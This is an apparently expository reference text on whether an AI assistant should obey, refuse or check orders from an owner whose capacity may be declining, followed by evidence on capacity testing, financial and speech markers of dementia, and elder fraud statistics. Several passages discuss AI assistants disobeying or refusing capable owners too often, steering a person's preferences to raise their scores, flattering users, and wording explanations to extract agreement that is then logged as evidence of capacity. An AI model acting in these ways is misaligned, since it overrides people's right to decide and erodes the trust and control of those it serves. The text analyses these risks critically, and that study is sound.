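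The machine did worse when its model left out something the person cared about. It disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if it had simply obeyed. An assistant that tracks the price of a café visit but not the value of company would wrongly conclude that the widow who likes to treat her friend Joan had slipped up by spending £90 a week on cake and taxis. Adding irrelevant factors to the model did much less damage, since the machine became more obedient than necessary but still learned.

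Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the machine obeys the first ten orders while testing whether its model fits them. If the model doesn't fit, the machine keeps obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience". Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but that machines also make mistakes, so people should sometimes reject a machine's refusal.

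Dementia breaks two of the model's assumptions, that the person's values are fixed and that her error rate is constant. An assistant that learned the widow's values when she was 72 would interpret her request for the café at 80 as a mistaken attempt to save for her grandchildren. It would favor her earlier values over her current ones, although nobody had decided that it should. The trial period wouldn't reveal the problem, because it takes place at the start, when she is well.

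### Preferences that change or that the assistant can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example close to a Ulysses contract. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

In their model, a person has several possible states of mind, each with its own scores for the same actions. A state of mind can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The assistant's actions can move the person from one state to another, and there may be no course of action that scores best in all of them.

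In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so he scores being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing one turns him into a believer, who scores seeing another at 100. Over three rounds, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100, 100 and 100, a total of 100, while leaving him alone totals 30. An assistant that maximised the total of the scores Bob gives at the time of each round would convert him, although he would have hated that result before he was converted.

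Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudge once she has started. Many people would want the assistant to push Diana but leave Bob alone. Because their scores are identical, no formula applied to the scores can distinguish the two cases. It would be equally unable to distinguish a widow who has discovered that she enjoys cafés from one whom a persistent caller has taught to enjoy giving him money.

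The paper compares eight objectives an assistant might pursue and finds that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The examples below show how four of them might apply to the widow who once said to save everything and now wants the café.

| What the assistant tries to satisfy | Probable effect on the widow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her evaluation at the start | It refuses the café | It locks in old wishes, however unhappy she becomes |
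| Her evaluation at each moment | It pays for the café | It gains by steering her towards wishes that are easier to satisfy |
| Her evaluation at the end | It does whatever she will finally approve of | It ignores her earlier views, so it has the most reason to manipulate her |
| All her possible evaluations, each at least as well as if the assistant did nothing | It probably leaves the savings alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

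Carroll and colleagues say that a common way of training language models, in which people rate answers after reading them, resembles the third row. They link it to such models' tendency to flatter.

The fourth objective looks like the safest choice for someone with dementia, but it depends on what "doing nothing" means. If an assistant already sends £200 a month to the widow's nephew, doing nothing could mean continuing the payments or stopping them, and the principle could justify either. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define. They also say that their deliberately simple examples, in which every score is known in advance, make the problem look easier than it is. They remain cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

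### A worked rule for obeying, refusing or checking

In all these models, the only person the assistant can consult is the one whose judgement is in doubt. The simple rule below is this reference's own illustration, not a published result, and it adds the option of a reliable outside check on her capacity. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the owner has capacity for this decision;
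- *g* is what she gains if the assistant follows a competent order;
- *l* is what she loses if it follows an incompetent one;
- *c* is the cost of the check, including the delay.

Suppose the owner is capable with probability *p*, obeying a capable owner gains *g*, obeying an incapable one loses *l*, and checking capacity reduces the payoff by *c*. Obeying at once yields *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average, and refusing yields 0. Checking first and then obeying only a capable owner yields *pg* − *c* on average. Checking is therefore better than obeying at once when the expected loss from obeying an incapable owner, (1 − *p*)*l*, is greater than *c*. The gain *g* doesn't affect this comparison because the assistant obeys a capable owner either way.

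Suppose an owner tells her assistant to put £10,000 into a friend's business. There is a 90% chance that she has capacity. Obeying is worth £2,000 to her if she has capacity, but loses her the whole £10,000 if she lacks it. A check costs £100. Obeying at once is therefore worth £1,800 − £1,000 = £800 on average, and checking first is worth £1,800 − £100 = £1,700. The assistant should check first, and should obey at once only if it is more than 99% sure that she has capacity.

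Now suppose she tells it to stop the monthly £200 to her nephew. Ten months without the payment would save her £2,000, so *g* is the same as before. If she didn't understand the order, her daughter can restart the payments and send what he missed, at a cost of perhaps £50 in time and awkwardness. Obeying is worth £1,800 − £5 = £1,795, and checking is still worth £1,700.

| Probability of capacity | Invest £10,000: obey | Stop the payment: obey | Either order: check |
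|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | £800 | £1,795 | £1,700 |
| 50% | −£4,000 | £975 | £900 |
| 20% | −£7,600 | £360 | £300 |

For the order to stop, obeying is better than checking at every probability, because obeying by mistake costs £50 and checking costs £100. Refusing is best only when the chance of capacity is below about 2.4%. How easily someone can undo an order can therefore matter more than *p*, and it is much easier to estimate.

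The assistant also obeys here because a mistake is easy to put right, which can still be true when the owner's judgement is very poor. In the off-switch game, by contrast, it defers because the owner's choice is evidence of what is good for her, and that reason weakens as her judgement fails.

But the loss must actually be small, and the effects of an instruction may be hard to reverse even if the instruction is easy to reissue. If the owner cancels her care agency, the agency may give her place to somebody else, and she may fall while she is alone. With a loss of £5,000, obeying is worth £1,300 and the assistant should check. The £50 figure also assumes that somebody notices the mistake. If it costs her £50 every month and nobody corrects it for twenty months, the loss reaches £1,000, which is enough to make checking worthwhile for an owner with a 90% chance of capacity. The cost of the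 check also matters. If a £2 phone call to her doctor could settle the question, it would be worth making even for the nephew's payment.

### Rights, bad checks and the assistant's own interests

The rule gives refusal a value of zero, as if refusing a capable woman's order did her no wrong. When no check is available, the assistant would obey the £10,000 order only if the chance that she has capacity is above 83%. At 80%, it would refuse, but an English court deciding on the balance of probabilities would find that she has capacity, so the decision would be hers even if it were unwise. A designer could add a penalty for wrongful refusals, but a large enough possible loss would still outweigh it, even though her legal right to decide does not depend on the sum.

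Real checks are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a check wrongly fails 10% of capable owners and wrongly passes 20% of incapable ones. Checking the £10,000 order is then worth £1,320, which is still better than obeying at once. But among 1,000 owners who each have a 90% chance of having capacity, the check would on average stop 90 capable people and 80 incapable ones, so most of the people it stopped would have been entitled to go ahead.

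The rule also treats each order separately. If each check costs an owner £2 in time and irritation, ten a day come to £7,300 a year, and she may stop reading the questions long before the year ends. But skipping checks on small orders leaves her open to theft. At a 90% chance that she has capacity, the rule lets through any loss below £1,000, so a thief could have her send £10,000 in eleven payments of about £909. She is probably about as able to judge the eleventh payment as the first, but the rule treats them as unrelated.

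Finally, the assistant or the company behind it would probably supply the numbers. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economics of delegation to AI agents, which may know more than the person they act for, have discretion, and be disloyal. He doubts that monitoring, the usual remedy, will work well on systems that decide very quickly and in ways people can't interpret. An assistant that gains when its owner says yes could word its explanations to get that answer, as in the models of Carroll and colleagues, and then record her agreement as a sign of capacity.

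The company could also gain from finding that she lacks capacity. Refusing a risky transfer protects it from blame, and treating "cancel my subscription" as a symptom keeps her paying. If a mistaken cancellation cost only £50, a biased estimate of *p* would make little difference to the cancellation request, because obeying would be the best choice unless the chance that she has capacity fell below 2.4%. To justify ignoring her, the company would have to exaggerate the harm of losing its product, and an outsider could check that claim without examining her.

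## Measurements of declining capacity in clinics, payment records and conversation

An assistant deciding whether to check a doubtful order needs some idea of how likely its owner is to have capacity. Clinicians estimate this by interviewing the owner about the decision. Economists have found signs of dementia in credit reports and bank accounts years before diagnosis, and computer scientists are looking for similar signs in speech and typed conversation. An assistant handles payments and conversations every day, but neither measures capacity directly.

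### Capacity interviews and tests of financial skill

The best-known structured interview is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed for medical decisions. A clinician explains the illness and the proposed treatment a little at a time, and scores the patient's answers on four abilities:

- understanding, which she demonstrates by repeating the explanation in her own words;
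- appreciation, meaning that she accepts that the explanation applies to her, or has a sensible reason to doubt it;
- reasoning, in which she compares the options and what each would lead to;
- expressing a choice.

The interview has no overall pass mark, so the clinician has to decide whether the answers are good enough for the particular decision. R., the man in Maine who wanted to find his supposed girlfriend, might have repeated an explanation of strokes well, but he would have done badly on appreciation because he did not believe he had ever had a stroke.

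A formal assessment of financial capacity covers the same four abilities, according to the case report *Late-Onset Erotomanic Delusions, Cognitive Impairment, and Ventriculomegaly in an Older Adult* (2026). An assessor might tell a woman that her care agency wants 20% more, then ask what that would do to her bank balance, whether she thinks the bill is hers, and what would happen if she refused to pay.

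Daniel Marson's group at the University of Alabama at Birmingham developed the Financial Capacity Instrument, in which people count money, pay bills, read a bank statement and judge an offer that may be a fraud. A low score can show that someone no longer manages his bills. The review *Conceptualisation of financial capability in adults with acquired cognitive impairment* (2025) describes a dispute over whether it also shows a lack of capacity. Darzins and colleagues, in Australia, argued that capacity depends on understanding and appreciating information, not on performing tasks. That view fits the English test better, since a man who can't work a banking app may still understand what he is giving his nephew.

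By contrast, the patient in the 2026 case report, a trained economist and former financial consultant, might well have passed a test of reading bank statements. But he sold his home and transferred roughly $200,000 while he held a fixed false belief about a romantic relationship. A screening test found cognitive impairment, but nobody assessed his financial capacity when he made the transactions, and according to the report, it can't now be determined from the record.

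### How often assessors agree

In 1997, Marson and colleagues asked physicians to judge the capacity of the same people from recorded interviews. The physicians usually agreed about healthy older people but agreed much less often about patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, for whom the judgement mattered most.

Later studies of hospital patients and psychiatrists suggest that the problem persists. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, examined 195 consecutive patients admitted to a university hospital ward. Thirty-eight clearly lacked capacity because they were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment. A senior psychiatrist judged that another 14 could not consent to treatment. Experienced clinicians identified eight of those 14, and a standard questionnaire identified five. The published percentages imply that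 the clinicians also found about five people unable to consent who the psychiatrist thought could. The psychiatrist may have been wrong in some of these cases, because no blood test or scan can settle who was right.

If the check had the same error rates as the clinicians on that ward, checking the £10,000 investment order would be worth about £1,210, which is still more than the £800 from obeying at once. But those clinicians were judging capacity to consent to treatment, and they might be more or less accurate about investment decisions.

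*Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) reports that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with mild cognitive impairment. The diagnosis seems to influence their judgement in both cases. Only 4% of psychiatrists use tools like the MacCAT-T. To make such tools easier to use, Karneboge and colleagues asked 21 experts what a patient needs to understand about the new antibody treatments for Alzheimer's disease, and the experts agreed on most of the features, benefits and risks. No comparable list exists for the many things an owner might ask an assistant to do with her money.

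*Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (2026) reports that there is still no standard procedure for judging capacity in these patients, so the treating physician decides, and judgments can differ widely between physicians. The trial protocol *Project DECIDE II* (2025) describes a plan to measure some of these differences. Dementia care managers will record their capacity interviews with patients who agree, and a physician or psychotherapist will judge the same recordings.

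### Screening scores and diagnoses

Doctors often begin with a short screening test such as the Mini-Mental State Examination, which is marked out of 30. The patient gives the date, remembers a few words, counts backwards and copies a drawing. It includes no questions about the patient's savings or about anyone who might be asking for them.

Cognitive test scores do not cleanly separate people with dementia from people without it. *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used set of recordings in which people with Alzheimer's disease scored anywhere from 2 to a perfect 30. A score also does not establish which decisions a person can make, since a woman who scores 18 may still be able to choose who should have her piano, and a man who scores 28 may be unable to resist a fraudster he believes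 he loves.

The same caution applies to a diagnosis or a complaint of memory loss. In *The WALLET Study*, a small feasibility study, researchers went through older people's current-account statements and then interviewed them about the findings. It concluded that its results did not support treating everyone with memory loss as financially incapable. Some people with poor memories can still manage because they have good habits, simple finances or a relative who checks the bills.

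### Missed payments before diagnosis

Most Americans have a credit report, which records late payments even if the person doesn't remember them. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2020) linked such reports to the medical claims of 81,364 people on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The study included only people who lived alone, so that no spouse could take over the bills.

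Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of people who would develop dementia had an account at least 30 days overdue, against 7.3% of similar people who never received a diagnosis. By the quarter after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%. Subprime credit scores, which make borrowing harder and more expensive, became more common about two and a half years before diagnosis.

Press accounts usually report the six years and leave out the four-tenths of a percentage point. A gap that small is almost no help in predicting whether a particular person will be diagnosed. If 10% of people of a certain age will receive a diagnosis six years from now, learning that one person in that group has missed a payment raises her estimated chance only to about 10.5%. The Federal Reserve (2020) calculated that the extra problems attributed to dementia made up 10–20% of such events in this age group at their peak,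 so most of the events had other causes.

A much larger study began as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Staff Report 1106. Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, followed 2.4 million people over 18 years, of whom 477,324 received a dementia diagnosis. They compared each person with her own earlier record, as well as with people who had no diagnosis. On average, 7.6% of those who developed dementia had a late account six years before diagnosis, and the rate then rose:

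| Time | Increase in the chance of a late account |
|---|---|
| 5 years before diagnosis | 0.49 percentage points |
| 3 years before | 0.69 |
| 2 years before | 1.0 |
| The last year before | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| The first 6 months after | 3.1 |

For people living alone, these effects before diagnosis are two to three times as large as those Nicholas and colleagues found. Gresenz and colleagues attribute the difference to better matching. They linked the two sets of records by Social Security number, whereas Nicholas and colleagues had to use details such as neighbourhood and date of birth, which probably matched some people with a stranger's credit report.

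The developing illness probably causes the missed payments. Gresenz and colleagues found that people approaching a diagnosis of cancer, arthritis or a broken hip did not fall behind, which suggests that poor health in general is not responsible. Glaucoma showed a weak effect in the same direction as dementia, perhaps because people who can't see a bill well are more likely to miss it. People who would later develop dementia also had much the same credit scores as everyone else eight to ten years beforehand, when few would have had symptoms.

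It is less clear from the records how the illness causes payment problems. A person might forget a bill, spend too much, or lose the money to somebody else. Problems with credit cards began about six years before diagnosis and problems with mortgages only about three, possibly because more people pay their mortgages automatically. Automatic payments can also fail, for example when a bank replaces a card after a fraud and a person in the early stages of dementia doesn't manage to enter the new number.

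An AI assistant could enter the number for her, which would protect her credit score but also remove the sign that researchers hope to use. All of these records come from years when people paid their own bills or set up simple automatic payments, so nobody yet knows what early dementia looks like in the accounts of someone whose assistant pays every bill on time.

The size of the effect also varies by race. Two years before diagnosis, the chance of a late account had risen by about 2 percentage points among Black Americans and by 0.6 among White Americans. Gresenz and colleagues think that later diagnosis and smaller financial reserves explain part of the difference. An alarm based on late payments would therefore work differently for the two groups, and might flag people who are short of money but have no memory loss.

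### The $100,000 wealth gap

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that *Dementia and Long-run Trajectories in Household Finances* (Li, McGarry and colleagues, 2026) found a wealth gap of nearly $100,000 between households affected by dementia and others. The working paper, which has not yet gone through peer review, uses the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey with interviews every two years.

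According to *The Financial Impact of Cognitive Decline Before Dementia Diagnosis*, a summary by NBER, the research bureau that issued the paper, the gap in average wealth was about $30,000 six years before symptoms and grew to nearly $125,000 by the onset of dementia. About two-thirds of the gap at onset was in financial wealth. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), summarising Bloomberg, misreported the gap six years before symptoms as almost $100,000, which is how much it widened between then and onset.

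Averages can also exaggerate what happens to a typical household, because a few large fortunes affect them strongly. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, reported in McKnight's Senior Living's *Older adults at risk for dementia see fast declines in household wealth*, used medians, the wealth of the household in the middle. Eight years before onset, the two groups had almost the same median wealth, about $217,000 and $211,000. By onset, it was $104,360 among people with probable dementia and $187,123 among the others.

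Li and colleagues work by elimination. They consider six explanations for the widening gap and test each against the survey:

1. People with early dementia might earn less. Their earnings fell by only about $1,000 a year, and not until onset.
2. They might spend more on health care. Their medical spending did not rise beforehand.
3. They might give money away to qualify for Medicaid, which pays for nursing homes only when someone has little left. The survey showed no such transfers.
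4. They might expect to enjoy money less later and so spend it now. Their spending did not rise.
5. Losing money might bring on dementia. Worsening cognition predicted later losses of wealth, but losses of wealth did not predict worsening cognition.
6. They might be managing their money badly, which is the explanation left standing.

The losses were also concentrated in shares, bonds and investment accounts, which need attention. People who developed cancer, heart disease, lung disease or arthritis had no similar decline.

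The argument is plausible, but it relies on ruling out other explanations, which depends on how well the survey can detect each one. Small gifts to a grandson or a church may go unreported. Households also report their own wealth, so a person who forgets that she has an investment account will appear to have lost it. Gresenz and colleagues raise the general problem of self-reported finances when discussing an earlier study based on the same survey, and the problem is worse than usual here because the illness damages memory. Credit reports don't have that weakness, and they support the same conclusion.

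### Ten years of a British bank's records

*Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of everyday behaviour. Some of the researchers work for Lloyds Banking Group. When somebody registers a power of attorney with the bank, the attorney states whether the customer has lost financial capacity. The researchers matched 16,742 customers whose attorneys said they had lost capacity with 50,226 others of similar age, sex, income and neighbourhood, and compared the two groups on 344 measures over the ten years before registration.

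The differences tended to appear in this order:

- ten years before registration, more spending on charity, insurance and household bills;
- nine years before, less borrowing and everyday spending;
- eight years before, less travel and more support such as disability benefits;
- seven and six years before, less spending on hobbies and then on clothes and other self-care;
- four years before, less contact with the bank and less attention to the account;
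- two years before, more financial errors.

Errors such as lost cards and forgotten PINs, which banks would probably watch for most closely, came last and were rare. In the last five years, the group that lost capacity reported about five more lost or stolen cards per month for every 1,000 customers than the others did. They also logged in to online banking about once a month less, which matters because someone who no longer looks at her account can't notice a wrong payment.

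These are associations, and several have possible explanations other than dementia. A woman who is frail after a fall will also travel less, claim benefits and heat her house all day. Even the earliest differences may have little to do with dementia, because some were already present when the ten years began. The researchers had no medical records and relied on what the attorneys told the bank. Some people in the comparison group probably had undiagnosed dementia, which would make the differences look smaller than they are.

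### Owners who do not notice their own decline

People who notice their judgement slipping can ask for help before the decline shows up in bank records. In a 2024 paper, the economists Fabrizio Mazzonna and Franco Peracchi compared how older Americans thought their memory had changed with changes in their memory test scores. People tended to underestimate their decline. Those who had declined severely without realising it were more likely to lose wealth, mostly financial wealth, and the losses fell mainly on richer people who had been active in the stock market.

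Unawareness might cause such losses, since people who still trust their judgement keep trading. It might also be a sign that the disease has reached parts of the brain that matter for judgement, in which case telling people about their decline would help less. Li and colleagues offer some evidence that knowing helps. Among people who reported a diagnosis of a memory problem by the time dementia began, the wealth gap stopped growing afterwards and even narrowed, while it kept widening for those diagnosed late or not at all. But people with a timely diagnosis may also have more attentive families, who would have stepped in anyway.

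Overconfidence can also make a married person slower to hand over control of money to their spouse. Nicholas and colleagues cite research in which 80% of the people who managed a couple's money kept doing so after their cognition had declined to a level consistent with dementia.

John Ameriks and colleagues reported in 2023 that older Americans with savings see handing over control at the wrong time as a substantial risk, and that they worry especially about doing it too late because nobody has noticed their decline. They expect to make this mistake without knowing it, so resolving to hand over "when I start to slip" offers little protection.

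Gresenz and colleagues found that, until about fifteen months before diagnosis, people who shared a home with another adult of similar age fell behind on payments about as much as people living alone. One possible reason is that a husband, for example, trusts his wife with the money because she has always been good at managing it.

### Detecting decline in speech and chat

People with early Alzheimer's disease often pause more, lose words, repeat themselves and use vague expressions such as "that thing". In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could spot these signs in recordings of 237 people describing a drawing of a child stealing biscuits in a kitchen. They trained and tuned the models on recordings of 166 people and tested them on the other 71.

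The best model's F1 score, which falls when a model misses impaired people or flags healthy ones, was 0.83. Given one impaired speaker and one healthy speaker, it would have correctly picked the impaired one about 91% of the time. But the healthy speakers in the test averaged 29 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and the impaired speakers averaged 19, a difference that a relative would probably notice without a computer. The recordings also all came from the same task and collection.

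Cui and colleagues tested a system that analyses the sound of speech as well as the words. It was right 89% of the time on English recordings of people describing the same kitchen scene. They then tried more varied material, recording 166 people at two Beijing hospitals as they named animals, described two pictures and talked about their lives. Models trained for each task had accuracies of 51% to 64% on those recordings.

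The comparison puts the Beijing system at a disadvantage, because it had to sort speakers into three categories, while the English system had only two, healthy and Alzheimer's disease. The extra category was mild cognitive impairment, which is the hardest to recognise and the most useful to catch early. In another experiment, the system was trained on only one of the four Beijing tasks, and combining its answers on all four raised accuracy to 70%. That result is encouraging, but the test speakers came from the same hospitals as the training speakers. Neither study tested its system on people using an assistant at home.

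Owners mostly talk or type to an assistant about their own affairs. Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to this in *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*. A chatbot asked 153 Americans aged 55 or over about their work, families, hobbies and memories, and a language model then read the typed answers. The best version classified 23 of the 31 people in the test group correctly (74%), while calling everyone healthy would have been right for 20. The published scores imply that the model caught eight of the eleven people with perceived decline and wrongly flagged five of the other twenty. Models that used ordinary questionnaires and cognitive tests did better than models that read the conversation.

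The bigger problem is that the model learned to predict each person's answer, given before the interview, to the question "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?" Someone with dementia who felt perfectly well would have counted as healthy. A model trained on such answers could become good at finding worried people and miss those who most need someone else to notice their decline. Gautam and colleagues call the result perceived decline and do not offer it as a diagnosis.

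### When the assistant mishears

Voice assistants usually turn speech into text first, and this step works less well for some people with cognitive impairment. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the speech-recognition model Whisper, both small enough to run on a laptop. They used recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as an order to turn on the bedroom light. Compared with healthy speakers, both versions made more mistakes with speakers who had dementia but not with those who had mild cognitive impairment.

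The larger version narrowed the gap, so some of the problem may disappear as models improve. But reading a short sentence aloud is easier than explaining what one wants, and the study left out the four people with the most severe impairment. It also left out a command to call a telephone number, because the software made many errors with it for everybody. Sums of money and account numbers could cause similar errors.

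A misheard order can be mistaken for a symptom. If an owner says "stop the payment to Alan" and the assistant hears "stop the payment for the van", its log contains a strange instruction that she never gave. Earlier research cited by Cohn and colleagues found that dementia detectors did better on transcripts with recognition errors left in, because the errors were themselves a clue to dementia. But an unfamiliar accent, a quiet voice or a cheap microphone can also cause errors. Speech software makes more mistakes with African American English, for example, so a detector that relied on those mistakes might flag healthy Black owners more often.

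### A thousand users and one detector

Suppose a company runs a detector on 1,000 owners, 50 of whom are cognitively impaired. The detector flags 80% of impaired people (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of unimpaired people unflagged (its specificity). Both figures are respectable compared with those in the studies above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 40 | 10 | 50 |
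| Not impaired | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detector classifies most people correctly, but 95 of the 135 it flags, or 70%, are not impaired. Unimpaired owners are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones. In a study of 1,000 people, half of them impaired, the same detector would flag 400 impaired people and 50 others, so 89% of its alarms would be correct. About half of the speakers in the test by Taherinezhad and colleagues were impaired.

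At the error rates implied by the chatbot interviews, the 1,000 owners would set off about 36 correct alarms and 238 false ones, so about 13% of the alarms would be correct.

Running the detector more often produces more false alarms. If each monthly check had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging an unimpaired owner, about 72% of unimpaired owners would have at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who have always rambled.

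A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, applying it to the 135 flagged owners would leave 32 impaired people and nine or ten unimpaired people, so about 77% of the remaining alarms would be correct. It would miss eight of the 40 impaired people the first test had found. Two tests of the owner's speech are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes, so it would be better to combine a speech test with one that detects changes in her payments.

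Even the 40 correct alarms identify only impairment, and people with impairment may still have capacity. If half of those 40 people can still decide about their care agency, only 20 of the 135 flagged owners (about 15%) lack capacity for that decision.

### What a signal justifies, and who objects

On these numbers, an alarm is only a reason to look more closely. The assistant might ask the owner to explain an unusual order or suggest that she see a doctor. It has no grounds to treat her as incapable, since most flagged owners are not even impaired. The alarm could still justify a simple check before a large payment that she could never recover.

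Her answers about the payment would be better evidence than her pauses or her credit score, because the legal test is whether she can understand and weigh that payment. None of the three studies on detecting decline in speech and chat compared its results with a clinician's assessment of capacity to make a financial decision. A change from her own habits would also be better evidence than a difference from other people's, because late payment by someone who has always paid late is probably not a sign of decline.

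Researchers still want to build detectors, and the Ukrainian finance site Minfin (2026), reporting on the same Bloomberg article, describes two projects. Nicholas has initial funding for an AI model that would search twenty years of credit data for patterns linked to dementia and give doctors a risk score. Gresenz's team has analysed thousands of measures in anonymised credit records and hopes to submit the work for peer review within months. Both projects aim to identify people who may need a cognitive examination. Screening this way would be much cheaper than giving everyone a brain scan from the age of 55. The researchers say their tools are not ready for medical use.

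Nicholas has also considered letting banks use such a score when they decide whether to delay a suspicious transaction. This use draws the strongest objections. A compliance executive at the American bank M&T told Bloomberg that banks should not diagnose dementia, that any such decision would need very strict oversight, and that one unusual transaction should not be enough to restrict a customer's access to her account. M&T does train staff to recognise financial abuse of older customers, so he objects to banks making medical judgements rather than to their watching for signs of abuse.

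Minfin reports concerns that people whom a bank marks as vulnerable might find it harder to get credit or a job. In the example of 1,000 owners, 95 would be marked wrongly. A leaked list of people with failing judgement would also be very useful to fraudsters. Vedomosti notes that some people would rather not learn that they may have an incurable illness. A warning would be especially unwelcome from an assistant they bought to pay bills.

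More detailed data would probably improve detection but be more intrusive. Nicholas says that bank transactions and purchases could reveal impulsive spending that credit reports miss, but she accepts that using them starts to look like an invasion of privacy. She also thinks few patients would want a doctor to ask for their Amazon history before checking their cholesterol. An assistant may already hold that history, along with its owner's messages and late-night questions. In the British study, customers had agreed to the use of anonymised records for research, which is very different from agreeing to let the bank assess each of them for dementia.

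Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. A family sued JPMorgan after a client developed dementia and his fortune shrank from at least $50 million to $1.5 million. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed the case because there was not enough evidence that the bank knew about his impairment and its effect on his decisions. The family has appealed. If a bank becomes liable by knowing about a client's impairment, every alarm from a detector could create liability, even though 95 of the 135 alarms in the example are false.

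## Surveys, case files and trials on elder financial exploitation

Elder financial exploitation is the illegal or improper use of an older person's money or property. Strangers do it through fraud, relatives and carers mostly by taking it directly, and guardians and people with power of attorney by misusing their legal authority over the accounts. A source that counts fraud by strangers well is usually unreliable on theft by relatives, so each figure depends heavily on who collected it and how.

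The vocabulary also varies. According to *Extended editorial* (2025), a review of fraud research on ageing, "financial abuse" usually means abuse by people close to the victim. It also cites a definition under which a scam can be deceptive and clearly unethical but lawful.

### What surveys find

The best-known estimate for fraud by strangers comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by David Burnes and colleagues, which pooled twelve studies and found that about one in 18 cognitively intact older Americans falls victim each year. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) points out that all twelve studies had a moderate to high risk of bias. To be counted, a victim has to notice the fraud, remember it and admit it to an interviewer.

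Surveys about relatives and carers have the same problem. Ron Acierno and colleagues telephoned 5,777 Americans aged 60 or over for a 2010 study, and 5.2% reported current financial abuse by a family member. Janey Peterson and colleagues interviewed 4,156 older people in New York State for a 2014 study and found that 2.7% had experienced financial exploitation in the past year. Relatives were responsible in nearly 58% of those cases, and home care aides in about 15%. The two studies asked different questions in different places, which may explain why one rate is almost double the other.

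Neither approach works well for people with moderate or severe dementia, who often can't answer such questions reliably. The relatives who could answer for them include some of the people most likely to have taken the money.

### Why the official totals differ

In 2025, Americans aged 60 and over reported $7.75 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, according to HousingWire's summary of the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). They filed 201,266 complaints, about 37% more than the year before, and their losses rose 59%. Investment fraud caused the largest losses, at $3.52 billion, followed by fake technical support at $1.04 billion. People in their 30s and 40s reported $4.6 billion in losses, according to AARP, an advocacy organisation for older Americans.

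People aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, in 2024, about half the nearly $4.9 billion they reported to the FBI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the commission estimates the true loss at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows how many victims don't report their losses, and a few very large unreported losses would greatly change the total.

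Banks are another source of data, and they can report a suspicious payment even if the customer never complains. *Elder Financial Exploitation*, an analysis by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, covers 155,415 reports filed between June 2022 and June 2023. The reports involved about $27 billion.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $7.75 billion (FBI) | 2025 | Losses people aged 60+ reported as internet crime |
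| $2.4 billion (FTC) | 2024 | Losses people aged 60+ reported to the commission |
| $10.1–81.5 billion (FTC) | 2024 | The same losses, adjusted for people who did not report |
| About $27 billion (FinCEN) | June 2022–June 2023 | Suspicious activity reported by financial firms, including failed attempts |
| $28.3 billion (an AARP estimate cited by FinCEN) | One year | Estimated losses to strangers and to people the victim knew |

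The last two figures are close only by coincidence. FinCEN warns that its total may include duplicates and typing errors, and may count the same money both entering and leaving an account. The total also leaves out many small thefts, because banks generally have to report suspicious activity only if it adds up to at least $5,000. A carer who took $80 a week would need more than a year to reach that amount.

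Prosecutors' figures cover another group of victims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Annual Report 2025* lists 283 enforcement actions involving $2.36 billion and just over a million victims, or about $2,300 each, while the average complainant to the FBI's centre lost $38,500. People who lose a few dollars to a fake lottery probably rarely complain to the FBI, but prosecutors can find thousands of them in one fraudster's records.

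The FBI's numbers have grown quickly from just over $3 billion in 2022, though some of the growth could come from more people reporting. The FTC attributes much of the rise in its figures to more victims with very large losses, often $100,000 or more. These totals don't show how many victims had dementia.

### Who takes the money

About 80% of the reports FinCEN examined concerned strangers, and about 20% concerned people the victim knew. AARP's estimate, in dollar terms, is nearly the reverse. Yu and colleagues cite the same AARP study as putting fraud by strangers at just over $8 billion a year, which leaves about $20 billion, or roughly 70% of the total, taken by everyone else.

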